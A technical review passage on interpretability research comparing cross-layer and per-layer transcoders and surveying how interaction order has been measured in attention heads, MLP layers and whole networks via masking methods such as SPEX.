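Lange and colleagues also found a prompt for which the two kinds of transcoder suggest different mechanisms. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The model may only be recalling memorised text, or it may also be using general knowledge of grammar.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The graph also connects words of the licence directly to the "sell" features, and these connections may represent memorisation. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general grammar with a small memorised correction.

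The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. The important features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual words or are active on almost any text. This suggests that the model looks up a memorised continuation.

The present-tense features do seem to represent something general. They fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 controls. Steering them in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. These experiments show that the features affect the original model's choice of verb form, but not how much the memorised prediction normally depends on them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may be right in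 this case and the PLTs wrong.

PLTs can also represent the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a single-layer transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately. When 5 percent of the data was one repeated input, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole input. The original layer had order 1, since each output depended on one entry, but a feature that fires only when all three entries are present has order 3.

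The cause is again the sparsity penalty, which is smaller for one feature that covers the whole input than for three separate ones. Text repeated as often as the MIT licence could have the same effect on either kind of transcoder.

Olah notes that a PLT can diverge only so far from the original network because it has to match that network after every layer. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but it can use features from much earlier layers to do so. Matching each layer therefore constrains a CLT less, as the XOR network shows.

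In late layers, PLTs are also less accurate than a simpler replacement for the MLP, a small selection of the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well different replacements for MLP layers in Gemma 3 match each layer's response to small changes in its input, and the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the selected neurons. So a disagreement between a CLT and PLTs doesn't prove that the CLT is wrong, but it is a reason to run further experiments on the original model.

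Neurons and CLT features can be compared on one well-studied task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that help by promoting years above the starting year and suppressing those below it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT trained on the same model. Some of its features were much narrower than these neurons. One was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that training transcoders to be sparse is likely to produce such narrow features, so depth collapse need not be involved.

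### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

The XOR network has only 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may not be feasible for larger problems. If the network combined m XORs instead of two, a table of all the inputs that make the expression true would need 2ᵐ features, or more than a million for 20 XORs.

However, a single step can compute the expression without a lookup table. With 0/1 inputs, a + b + 2c + 2d equals 3 exactly when both XORs are true, so the step can take a gate that fires at 3 or more and subtract a gate that fires at 4 or more. Two gates are enough for any number of XORs, although the weights double with each additional pair of inputs. So the growth of lookup tables doesn't rule out depth collapse in larger networks, though training might not find such weights.

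Other researchers have questioned whether unfaithfulness matters unless it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One suggested testing the XOR models on values other than +1 and −1. For example, if a = 2, b = −2 and c = d = 1, then e is 3 and i is 2 in the original network, even though c XOR d is false. The CLT's training data contained no inputs like these, so there is no reason to expect the CLT to give the same result.

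Lange and colleagues welcomed the suggestion but replied that agreement on new inputs would not be enough. Two models could multiply numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and always give the same answers. They answered a similar objection, that one layer can compute this function perfectly well, by saying that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

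Either circuit can predict outputs on ordinary inputs. The difference matters when predicting the effect of removing an intermediate feature, because only a circuit that contains that feature can give the right answer.

### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues propose several untested changes to CLTs. They consider it most promising to penalise the sum of a feature's decoder lengths instead of the length of the joined vector. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be N instead of √N, before tanh is applied. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used this kind of sum in 2024 for crosscoders, a broader family of dictionaries that read from and write to several layers. They noted that penalising the joined vector's length gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and the total number of active features, but is less suitable for finding features specific to one layer.

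Jakob Hansen tried the summed penalty while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh function may be the reason. In the earlier example with 16 layers, changing the length from 4 to 16 raises the penalty only from 0.999 to almost 1. The summed penalty might make more difference without tanh, or with a smaller c.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and five decoders per feature, this would require at most 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. A feature could still skip steps within its range, so the restriction would not have prevented the shortcut in the two-layer XOR network. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried similar windows on crosscoders, the loss changed steadily with window size, and no size stood out as the best compromise. They did not measure faithfulness.

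Training could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, although this might create spurious features in layers that do little. Or it could reward features whose activations match those of real neurons.

Olah tested a different remedy, Jacobian matching, on the absolute-value problem. This method penalises differences in how the transcoder's and the original layer's outputs respond to small changes in the input. It removed the feature for the repeated input but left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah cautions against requiring a perfect match in real models, because a layer's response also reflects unrelated features that share the same neurons.

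The same comparison would reveal the shortcut in the XOR network. In the original second layer, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount when both XORs are true. In the CLT, no second-layer feature is active in that case, so i does not change.

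## What interaction order has been measured inside single layers?

An attention head's score for a pair of token positions has order exactly 2 in the features at those positions. Ordinary MLP layers have no such exact limit, but on typical text a linear map (order 1) can replace many of them, one at a time, with little effect on the model's predictions.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they can't show why a head attends to one position instead of another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can, called QK attribution after the query and the key.

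A head's score for query position q and key position k is the dot product of two linear projections of the residual stream, one at each position. Sparse autoencoders describe the stream at each position as a sum of features plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Each feature has an activation a and a fixed direction v. Multiplying out the dot product gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) × aⱼ(k) × w(i, j) + terms that contain a bias or an error,

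where w(i, j) is the dot product of the query projection of vᵢ and the key projection of vⱼ. No term contains more than one feature from each position, so the score has order at most 2. This follows from the algebra and holds on every input, provided that the error terms are kept and the normalisation denominators are fixed. In models with rotary position encodings, w(i, j) also depends on the distance between the positions.

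Terms that pair a feature with a bias have order 1. Both these terms and terms that pair two features appear when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias interacts with "correct answer" features on the key side, so certain heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. They do so more strongly when query-side features indicate that the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer.

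An attention score can also be the sum of several unrelated pairwise feature interactions. After a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In one interaction, "Mary" features on the query side pair with features for the token after "Mary" on the key side. In another, features for names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak.

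### Bananas and yellow

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Two groups of attention heads attend from the colour word back to "banana" and compare the two directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

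| Feature pair | Effect on score of "concordance" heads | Effect on score of "discordance" heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

Concordance heads that attend to "banana" activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". Discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

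The researchers tested this explanation on the yellow prompt by changing only the query-side input to these heads. They strengthened one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

The experiment confirms that the colour features control where these heads attend, but it doesn't measure the second difference, because the fruit stayed the same. A head that preferred yellow regardless of the fruit would have reacted the same way. The evidence for an interaction comes from the attributions, which assign the contribution to the pair. Repeating the intervention with a strawberry would test for the interaction directly.

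The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23?", query-side features for numbers separated by 5 interact with the "5" feature on the key side, raising the concordance score and lowering the discordance score. If 6 replaces 5, both effects reverse. Here too, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first calculates the answer.

### From scores to attention

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which can have a much higher order. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first receives 88 percent of the attention. If the second score rises to 4, the first position's share falls to 12 percent, even though its own score is still 2. Each weight therefore depends on features at every position the head can attend to. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions to every score, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

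Softmax also combines pairs of features within a single score, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so two separate pairs can produce an interaction among four features.

Heads can also act as backups for one another. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to change its prediction. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". This would be an OR-like interaction between heads, which single-head attributions cannot show.

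### MLP layers with order 2 by design

Many current language models use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two linear projections of the layer's input, after passing one of them through a non-linear function. Removing that function gives a bilinear layer, whose neurons compute

(w · x)(v · x),

where x is the input and w and v are weight vectors. The layer's outputs are weighted sums of these products. They have order at most 2 in any set of features that add up to x, and this is exact on every input.

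*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as models with gated layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. Limiting MLP layers to order 2 therefore seems to worsen performance only slightly.

It also lets researchers read interactions directly from the weights. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues examined a feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". Its strongest interactions pair negation features with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither type has much effect alone, so the feature resembles an AND gate.

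To simplify such a feature, they collect its pairwise weights in a symmetric matrix and find the matrix's eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The feature's pre-activation is then

λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

The "not good" feature has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), so the two corresponding terms form a difference of squares, like the product xy in the earlier example. A sentiment feature alone contributes about equally to both squares, so its contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the positive square outweigh the negative one. These two terms alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the "not good" feature's activation.

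Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, but they found similar simplicity elsewhere. In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most features, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

Writing the pre-activation in terms of the eigenvectors also changes its interaction order. Each squared term involves only one projection uᵢ · x, so the pre-activation has order 1 in the projections and order 2 in the original features, with no approximation in either case.

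*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes ordinary gated neurons as approximately bilinear at high activations, because the non-linear function passes large positive values almost unchanged. A transcoder trained on such a layer may not preserve this structure. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's responses to small input changes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those of the real MLP, so the order of a transcoder's features is weak evidence about the order of the layer.

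### Polynomial approximations of an ordinary MLP

Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary MLP shows how much of the MLP's output variance lies at low degree. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best-fitting polynomial of a given degree when the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. A polynomial of degree 2 has interaction order at most 2, because no term contains more than two variables.

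The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron with a normally distributed pre-activation. The slope of the best linear fit equals the probability that the neuron is on. Similar calculations for the quadratic part give the following shares of the neuron's variance.

| How often the neuron is on | Linear part | Quadratic part | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 16% of inputs | 37% | 43% | 20% |
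| 2.3% of inputs | 9% | 26% | 65% |

Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to recognise handwritten digits and approximated it with a quadratic function. At the end of training, the approximation explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs on synthetic images. They drew these images from a mixture of normal distributions that matched the mean and covariance of each digit class.

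The linear approximation's fit worsened sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit barely changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was learning mainly quadratic features during this period.

The linear part still mattered for the real network's accuracy, which fell below 50 percent when four directions identified by the linear approximation were removed from the images. Removing all ten reduced accuracy to chance, although people could still read the digits.

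The table makes the figure of 95 percent less surprising, since a neuron that is on half the time would exceed it without any training. Sparse features are harder to approximate, and in a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the average feature is on for only 0.4 percent of tokens. The result for digits therefore doesn't imply that quadratic functions would approximate a language model's sparse features equally well.

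### Linear replacements in language models

For language models, researchers have mostly tested replacing layers with linear maps. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP layer at a time with the best linear map and measured the increase in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The tests used Wikipedia text and six models.

In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9 percent for layer 10 but 513 percent for the first layer. For most middle layers in both models, the increase was small.

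The average hides differences between tokens. For most tokens, the linear map did almost as well as the MLP, but a few depended heavily on the non-linear part. A token's identity didn't predict whether it would be one of these few. Tokens that depended on the non-linear part in one set of texts showed essentially no consistent tendency to do so in another. Balogh found that the surrounding context was a better, though still weak, predictor.

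A layer might also be easy to replace because it does little. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports the effect of two changes to the last block of Mistral 7B, where a block is an attention layer and an MLP layer. Skipping only the MLP raised perplexity by 3.05 points, while replacing the whole block with a linear map raised it by 1.71. The linear map therefore reproduced some of the block's useful computation.

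In Mistral 7B, the share of variance that a linear map explained rose from 17 percent in the first block to 93 percent in the last. The map used only the stream at the same token position, so the low value for the first block may partly reflect information that attention brought from other positions rather than non-linearity.

The approximations also failed in combination. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the variance explained fell from 94 to 60 percent and perplexity rose by 151 points. Errors accumulated in the residual stream, and each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks. A linear approximation that is accurate on a layer's usual inputs can therefore fail when other layers change.

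### One feature at a time

Linear maps on the whole stream don't show which features interact. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how individual input features map to output features in MLP layers of Pythia models. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. Each autoencoder kept 32 features active per token, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections between active input and output features.

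The strength of a connection is the derivative of the output feature with respect to the input feature, and these derivatives form the Jacobian matrix. Training penalised their absolute values so that each output feature would respond noticeably to only a few inputs. The Jacobian was much sparser than with standard autoencoders, with only a small loss of accuracy. It was also sparser in trained language models than in models with random weights, so the sparsity seems to reflect something the models learned.

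Farnik and colleagues measured one output feature as a function of one input feature, with the other inputs held fixed. In a sample of 10,000 of these functions, 88 percent were linear, 10 percent were shaped like a JumpReLU and 2 percent were neither. In a test on Pythia-410M, they lowered the input feature by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. The derivative correctly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7 percent of connections.

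These results don't show that the layer has order 1, because the test measures curvature in one variable, while interaction order concerns what happens when several variables change together. For example, the product x₁x₂ has order 2 but would pass the test, since it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

The sparse Jacobian is more informative about order, because an output that depends on only three features has order at most 3. But a small derivative on one token doesn't rule out a larger effect when other features are active.

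### Autoencoders with interaction terms

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations by adding features together. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) added products of two and three features to this sum. They trained the new autoencoders on four language models and compared them with ordinary ones.

The extra terms made little difference to the reconstruction error. With one standard training method, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on GPT-2 small and from 1.59 to 1.65 on Gemma 2 2B. But the extra terms did change the features. When the researchers used a single feature to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, the average score improved by about 8 percent.

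In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature interact in a text about Starbucks. An ordinary autoencoder would need a separate feature to represent the company precisely. The same activation would have order 1 in this larger set of features and order 2 in "star" and "coffee". Since autoencoders with and without interactions reconstruct the activations about equally well, reconstruction error can't determine which description is better.

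The correlation between the interaction strength of the learned pairs and how often their features occur together was only 0.06, so the pairs don't simply reflect co-occurrence. A language model rated 70,000 of the pairs and gave 12 percent of them a score above 0.9 for matching a meaningful combined concept.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards such concepts by adding the directions of the two features to the residual stream. For 21 of 27 concepts, this worked better than steering with an ordinary autoencoder. But they didn't add the product terms, so the experiment tests the features more than their interactions. PolySAE describes activations at a single point in the network, so its interaction order isn't the order of a layer's map.

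### Adding 6 and 9

The addition features of Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example of a pairwise interaction that is unusually easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that interference between unrelated features often makes the fixed weights between transcoder features hard to interpret, but they could use these weights to understand the addition of small numbers.

An example is the lookup feature for final digits 6 and 9, which appeared earlier in the sum 36 + 59. Let dᵢ be 1 if the first number ends in i, and let eⱼ be 1 if the second ends in j. In idealised form, the feature is

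d₆e₉ + d₉e₆,

which has order 2 in the final digits. It is on for 36 + 59 but off for 36 + 58, 35 + 59 and 35 + 58, so the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This firing pattern is better evidence of an interaction than the suppression experiment described earlier.

In the next step, a feature for sums ending in 5 only has to add five lookup features, for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. That feature has order 1 in the lookup features and order 2 in the digits. A table for all final digits would need 55 lookup features, one for each unordered pair of digits. The lookup and sum features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, but the original MLP layers may split the computation differently.

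Llama 3.1 8B seems to use periodic functions instead. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced its base-10 addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which they grouped by period. A function with period 10 can also detect final digits through pairwise products, because

cos(2π(a + b)/10) = cos(2πa/10) cos(2πb/10) − sin(2πa/10) sin(2πb/10).

This has order 2 in the sines and cosines of the two numbers but needs only two products. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identified transcoder features that match these neurons. Removing the features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. This shows that the features matter for addition but doesn't measure their interaction order.

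### The missing measurement for ordinary MLPs

The studies measure interaction order in different variables and on different inputs, so their results can't be combined into a single number for a transformer layer.

| Map | Variables | Inputs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Autoencoder features at two positions | Any, with normalisation fixed | At most 2, exact |
| Bilinear MLP | Any features that add up to the input | Any | At most 2, exact |
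| ReLU network for digits | Pixels | Synthetic digits | Over 95% of variance at order 2 or below |
| GPT-2 and Pythia MLPs | Residual stream | Wikipedia text | Close to 1 in many layers, judged by perplexity |
| Pythia MLPs | Autoencoder features | General text | Not measured, but usually linear in one feature at a time |
| PolySAE decoder | Its own features | Web text | At most 3, by design |
| Addition lookup | Final digits | Sums of two numbers | 2, in idealised form |

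None of the studies of ordinary MLPs changed two sparse features separately and together to measure their second difference. The experiment would be feasible in Farnik and colleagues' setup. With 32 active features there are 496 pairs, so a complete pairwise test on one token would take 529 evaluations of the layer: one with every feature on, 32 with one feature off and 496 with two off. Including every triple would raise the total to 5,489.

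Such a test would still cover only the features active on that token. As the XOR network showed, it would also need a check that the altered inputs resemble ones the layer normally receives.

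## What interaction order has been measured from input to output?

Low-order terms explain most of how a sentiment classifier responds when random words are removed from a short film review. They explain less for question answering and long texts. Each measurement describes a single input, and the main search method for long texts can't reliably find terms above order 5. Another group has reported strong "high-order" interactions in many kinds of network, but it doesn't define order as the number of variables in a term.

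### Hiding parts of one input

The masking described earlier for image patches also works for the words or sentences of a text. Each part is either present (1) or masked (0), so the network's score is a function of these bits.

This function is specific to a single input. One example is XOR of two bits, with 0 as the baseline value that replaces a masked bit.

| Input | Both masked | Only first kept | Only second kept | Both kept | Second difference |
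|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If masking sets a bit to 0, the measured interaction order of XOR depends on the input. The order is 2 at (1, 1), where masking finds a pairwise interaction. It is 1 at (1, 0), because the second bit is already 0 and masking it changes nothing, and it is 0 at (0, 0). Similarly, the parity of 1,024 bits has order 3 around an input with three ones.

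If the baseline is the same for every input, the order over all inputs equals the largest order around any single input. The output at each input is the sum of the interactions measured there by masking, and each interaction depends only on the values of its own variables. So if no input has an interaction above order k, the whole function is a sum of functions of at most k variables. A sample of inputs gives only a lower bound on this order, since the sample may not include the input with the largest order.

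Whether masking detects an interaction also depends on the baseline. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for fractional inputs as well as bits. With a baseline of ½, the second difference at (1, 0) is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½, so masking now detects the interaction.

### Searching for interactions in long texts

A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and almost 4.5 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few terms are large. Its three-step method uses the +1/−1 coding and an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message when some of its symbols are wrong.

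1. Choose masks that sort the coefficients into 256 bins, so that the measurements give the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. Repeat the measurements after switching a chosen group of words from present to masked and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the words in its term.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which words are in the term, subtract the term and look for others.

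For a text of 216 to 466 words, this takes about 35,000 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues say that the terms have order below 5 "most of the time", but they don't report how many terms had each order. Their search also favours low orders. With the settings they used, the code guarantees recovery only if the order of the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5, so it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair of words but none for a set of five. The lack of higher-order terms in the results is therefore weak evidence that the models have none.

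Their individual examples have orders from 2 to 4. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the method found an interaction between "never" and "fails" in DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify film reviews. For a question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest third-order term for Llama 3.2 3B involved exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

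The fourth-order example comes from a trolley problem changed so that the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. One of the main interactions favouring the wrong answer involved both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem.

### How much of the variance is at low order?

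For shorter inputs, Kang and colleagues also fitted approximations that include every term up to a given order. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's score these approximations explained on new random masks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP contains questions that require operations such as counting or addition.

| Input | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
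|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 75% | 93% | 98% | Not fitted |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | Not fitted | Not fitted |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49% | 66% | 72% | Not fitted |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | Not fitted | Not fitted |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers estimated the coefficients from a limited number of masks. DistilBERT's score for short reviews is clearly concentrated on low orders, but the evidence is weaker for the Llama model that answered the questions. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, terms up to order 3 left 23 percent of the variance unexplained, although three sentences are always enough to answer the question.

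DistilBERT's architecture allows much higher orders. By the earlier count, attention alone could combine 365 positions in one term across its six layers, even without softmax. The trained model seems to use little of this capacity on short reviews.

For longer inputs, Kang and colleagues used the terms that SPEX selected. In reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, an average of 82 terms explained 71 percent of the variance, compared with 59 percent for single-word effects. For DROP texts of 256 to 511 words, the selected terms explained 48 percent and single-word effects 44 percent. The remaining variance could come from high-order terms or from many small low-order terms.

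Random masks also make some interactions hard to detect, like the AND of 20 bits in the earlier example. An AND of ten words is true in only one mask out of 1,024, so it adds almost nothing to the variance even if it decides the answer on the complete text. The table's percentages therefore measure low-degree concentration over half-masked texts, which may differ from concentration over ordinary texts.

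### Large terms and their subsets

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX. It fits a collection of decision trees to the model's scores on masked inputs, then calculates the trees' coefficients exactly.

Keeping only about 200 coefficients gave equivalent accuracy for DistilBERT on reviews of 256 to 512 words, and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on captioned photographs divided into 60 to 85 patches and words. But a function with few terms can still have high order, as parity does in this coding.

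Butler and colleagues also found that when a high-order term is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too. To measure this, they listed the largest terms, removed one variable at a time from each, and scored each term by the fraction of the resulting smaller terms that were also on the list. If the list contains the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and the last scores ½, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The average is ⅞. In the reviews and captioned photographs, the average was consistently above 80 percent.

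This average includes single-variable terms, which automatically score 100 percent if the constant is on the list. If 60 of 100 terms were single variables or the constant, the others would need to average only 50 percent for the overall average to reach 80 percent. A second measure gave a stronger result. Almost every large term could be built one variable at a time from other terms on the list, a staircase pattern that also matters for learning.

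The pattern may be partly due to the +1/−1 coding, in which an AND of three words has a term for every subset of those words. A model that computed only this AND would score 100 percent. The result is evidence against parity-like interactions, but it doesn't show that the model also uses the smaller combinations separately.

### Interactions between attention heads

The same method works on parts of the network instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking the 96 heads in three consecutive layers at a time. They switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

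Heads interacted both within and across layers. The share of variance due to interactions rose markedly in deeper layers, especially for heads in the same layer. Taking interactions into account also helped in choosing which heads to remove. Models pruned this way were more accurate on other questions than models pruned according to the effects of single heads.

The experiment measures interaction order in the on/off states of the heads, not in the words of the question. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so their interaction must come from what the network does with their outputs. The experimental method may also contribute, because when the researchers removed heads, they scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate, which changed the effect of those heads. But they did this at every depth, so scaling alone doesn't explain why the interactions grew.

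### AND and OR interactions

Before these methods for long texts existed, a group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University measured interactions by testing every possible mask on small sets of variables. Cheng and colleagues used 10 patches for each MNIST handwritten digit and 12 for each CIFAR-10 photograph, which gives 1,024 masks per digit and 4,096 per photograph.

They divide the network's score into AND interactions, which have an effect only when all their patches are present, and OR interactions, which have an effect when at least one is present. An AND interaction is a single term in the 0/1 expansion. An OR of three patches would need seven:

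x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

Counting it as one OR interaction reduces the number of terms, but its order is still 3. The score can be divided in many ways, so Cheng and colleagues chose the division that minimized the total size of the interactions.

There were on average 21.8 salient interactions per MNIST image and 45.6 per CIFAR-10 image. An interaction was salient if its effect was more than 5 percent of the largest effect. Low-order interactions were stronger overall than high-order ones, and interactions of the four highest orders were almost absent.

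The method has to allow for small errors in the scores. An AND interaction of ten patches is an alternating sum of 1,024 scores. If the scores had independent errors of typical size 0.01, the sum would have a typical error of 0.32. Cheng and colleagues therefore allowed small adjustments to each score before calculating the interactions. This makes the list of important interactions cleaner, but it can't establish the exact order. A coefficient in +1/−1 variables is an average of the same 1,024 scores, so its typical error would be about 0.0003. Kang and colleagues chose that coding because it is less sensitive to noise.

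Cheng and colleagues compared layers using the linear classifiers mentioned earlier, one for each layer. Each "layerwise" result therefore covers the network from the input up to that layer, and the order is the number of inputs that interact.

Classifiers trained on early layers showed fewer high-order interactions than those trained on later layers, as expected if order builds up with depth. But in ResNet-20, an image classifier, and in DistilBERT and the larger BERT, the last layers mostly removed high-order interactions that earlier layers had introduced. Classifiers trained on a layer could miss interactions that were present in it but not useful for classification.

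Different networks trained on the same task shared more of their low-order interactions than of their high-order ones, and adding a little noise to the input changed the low-order ones less.

### Strong ends and a weak middle

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found strong interactions of low and high order but weak ones in between, which seems to conflict with these results. This U-shaped pattern appeared in image classifiers, language models, and networks for three-dimensional shapes and tabular data. In the networks they followed through training, it was visible by the tenth epoch.

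But Deng and colleagues use "order" for m, the size of the context around a pair of variables. For each pair, they keep m other parts of the input, mask the rest, and calculate the pair's second difference. They average this over contexts of size m, take the absolute value, and average again over pairs and inputs.

The function x₁x₂ has the same second difference in every context, so the pair's score is 1 at every "order" m, even though the function's degree is only 2. The table shows the scores of the pair x₁ and x₂ in several functions of 12 variables, before taking the absolute value.

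| Function | Degree | Score with no context | Score with 5 of the other 10 variables | Score with all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| AND of all 12 variables | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR of all 12 variables | 12 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With no context, the score is the coefficient on x₁x₂. With every other variable present, it is the sum of the coefficients on all terms that contain x₁ and x₂, whatever their degree. A high score at the largest "order" therefore doesn't imply high degree. The converse also fails, since OR (last row) has the highest possible degree but a non-zero score only at "order" 0.

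The group (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out in *Technical Note* that a score for a context of two variables mixes interactions among two, three and four variables. They propose a purified score that removes the contributions of smaller sets. At context size m, it averages the coefficients on terms of degree exactly m + 2, so x₁x₂ scores 1 at m = 0 and 0 at every other m. The U-shaped curve is based on the original score.

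### Does the U-shaped curve conflict with low degree?

A function of degree 3 can produce a U-shaped curve. One example, on 12 variables, is the sum of the products of all pairs minus 0.2 times the sum of the products of all triples. Every pair has the score 1 − 0.2m, where m is the number of other variables in the context. The score is 1 at m = 0, 0 at m = 5 and −1 at m = 10, so its absolute value is large at both ends and zero in the middle.

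A function with mostly high-degree terms can produce a similar curve. Suppose we choose the output for each of the 4,096 combinations of 12 bits independently from a normal distribution. On average, terms above order 2 then account for about 98 percent of the variance, and order 6 has the largest share. Yet the pair scores are weakest in the middle, because the second differences from the 252 contexts of five variables largely cancel when averaged. The resulting average is about 6 percent of the typical size at the ends, where each score comes from a single context.

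Deng and colleagues use a similar argument to attribute the curve to training. They assume that the gradients for different contexts average to zero, so the training signal is weakest at the orders with the most contexts. Their predicted curve resembles the measured one only after they replace the number of input variables with a much smaller effective number. The random function shows that averaging during measurement could produce the same shape without any training.

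Context size still seems to affect how networks behave. Deng and colleagues trained networks with an additional loss that discouraged interactions in nearly complete contexts. For the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap between training and test loss from 0.580 to 0.384. Discouraging interactions in small contexts raised the gap to 0.761. These experiments changed how interactions depend on context, so they don't show what limiting the degree would do.

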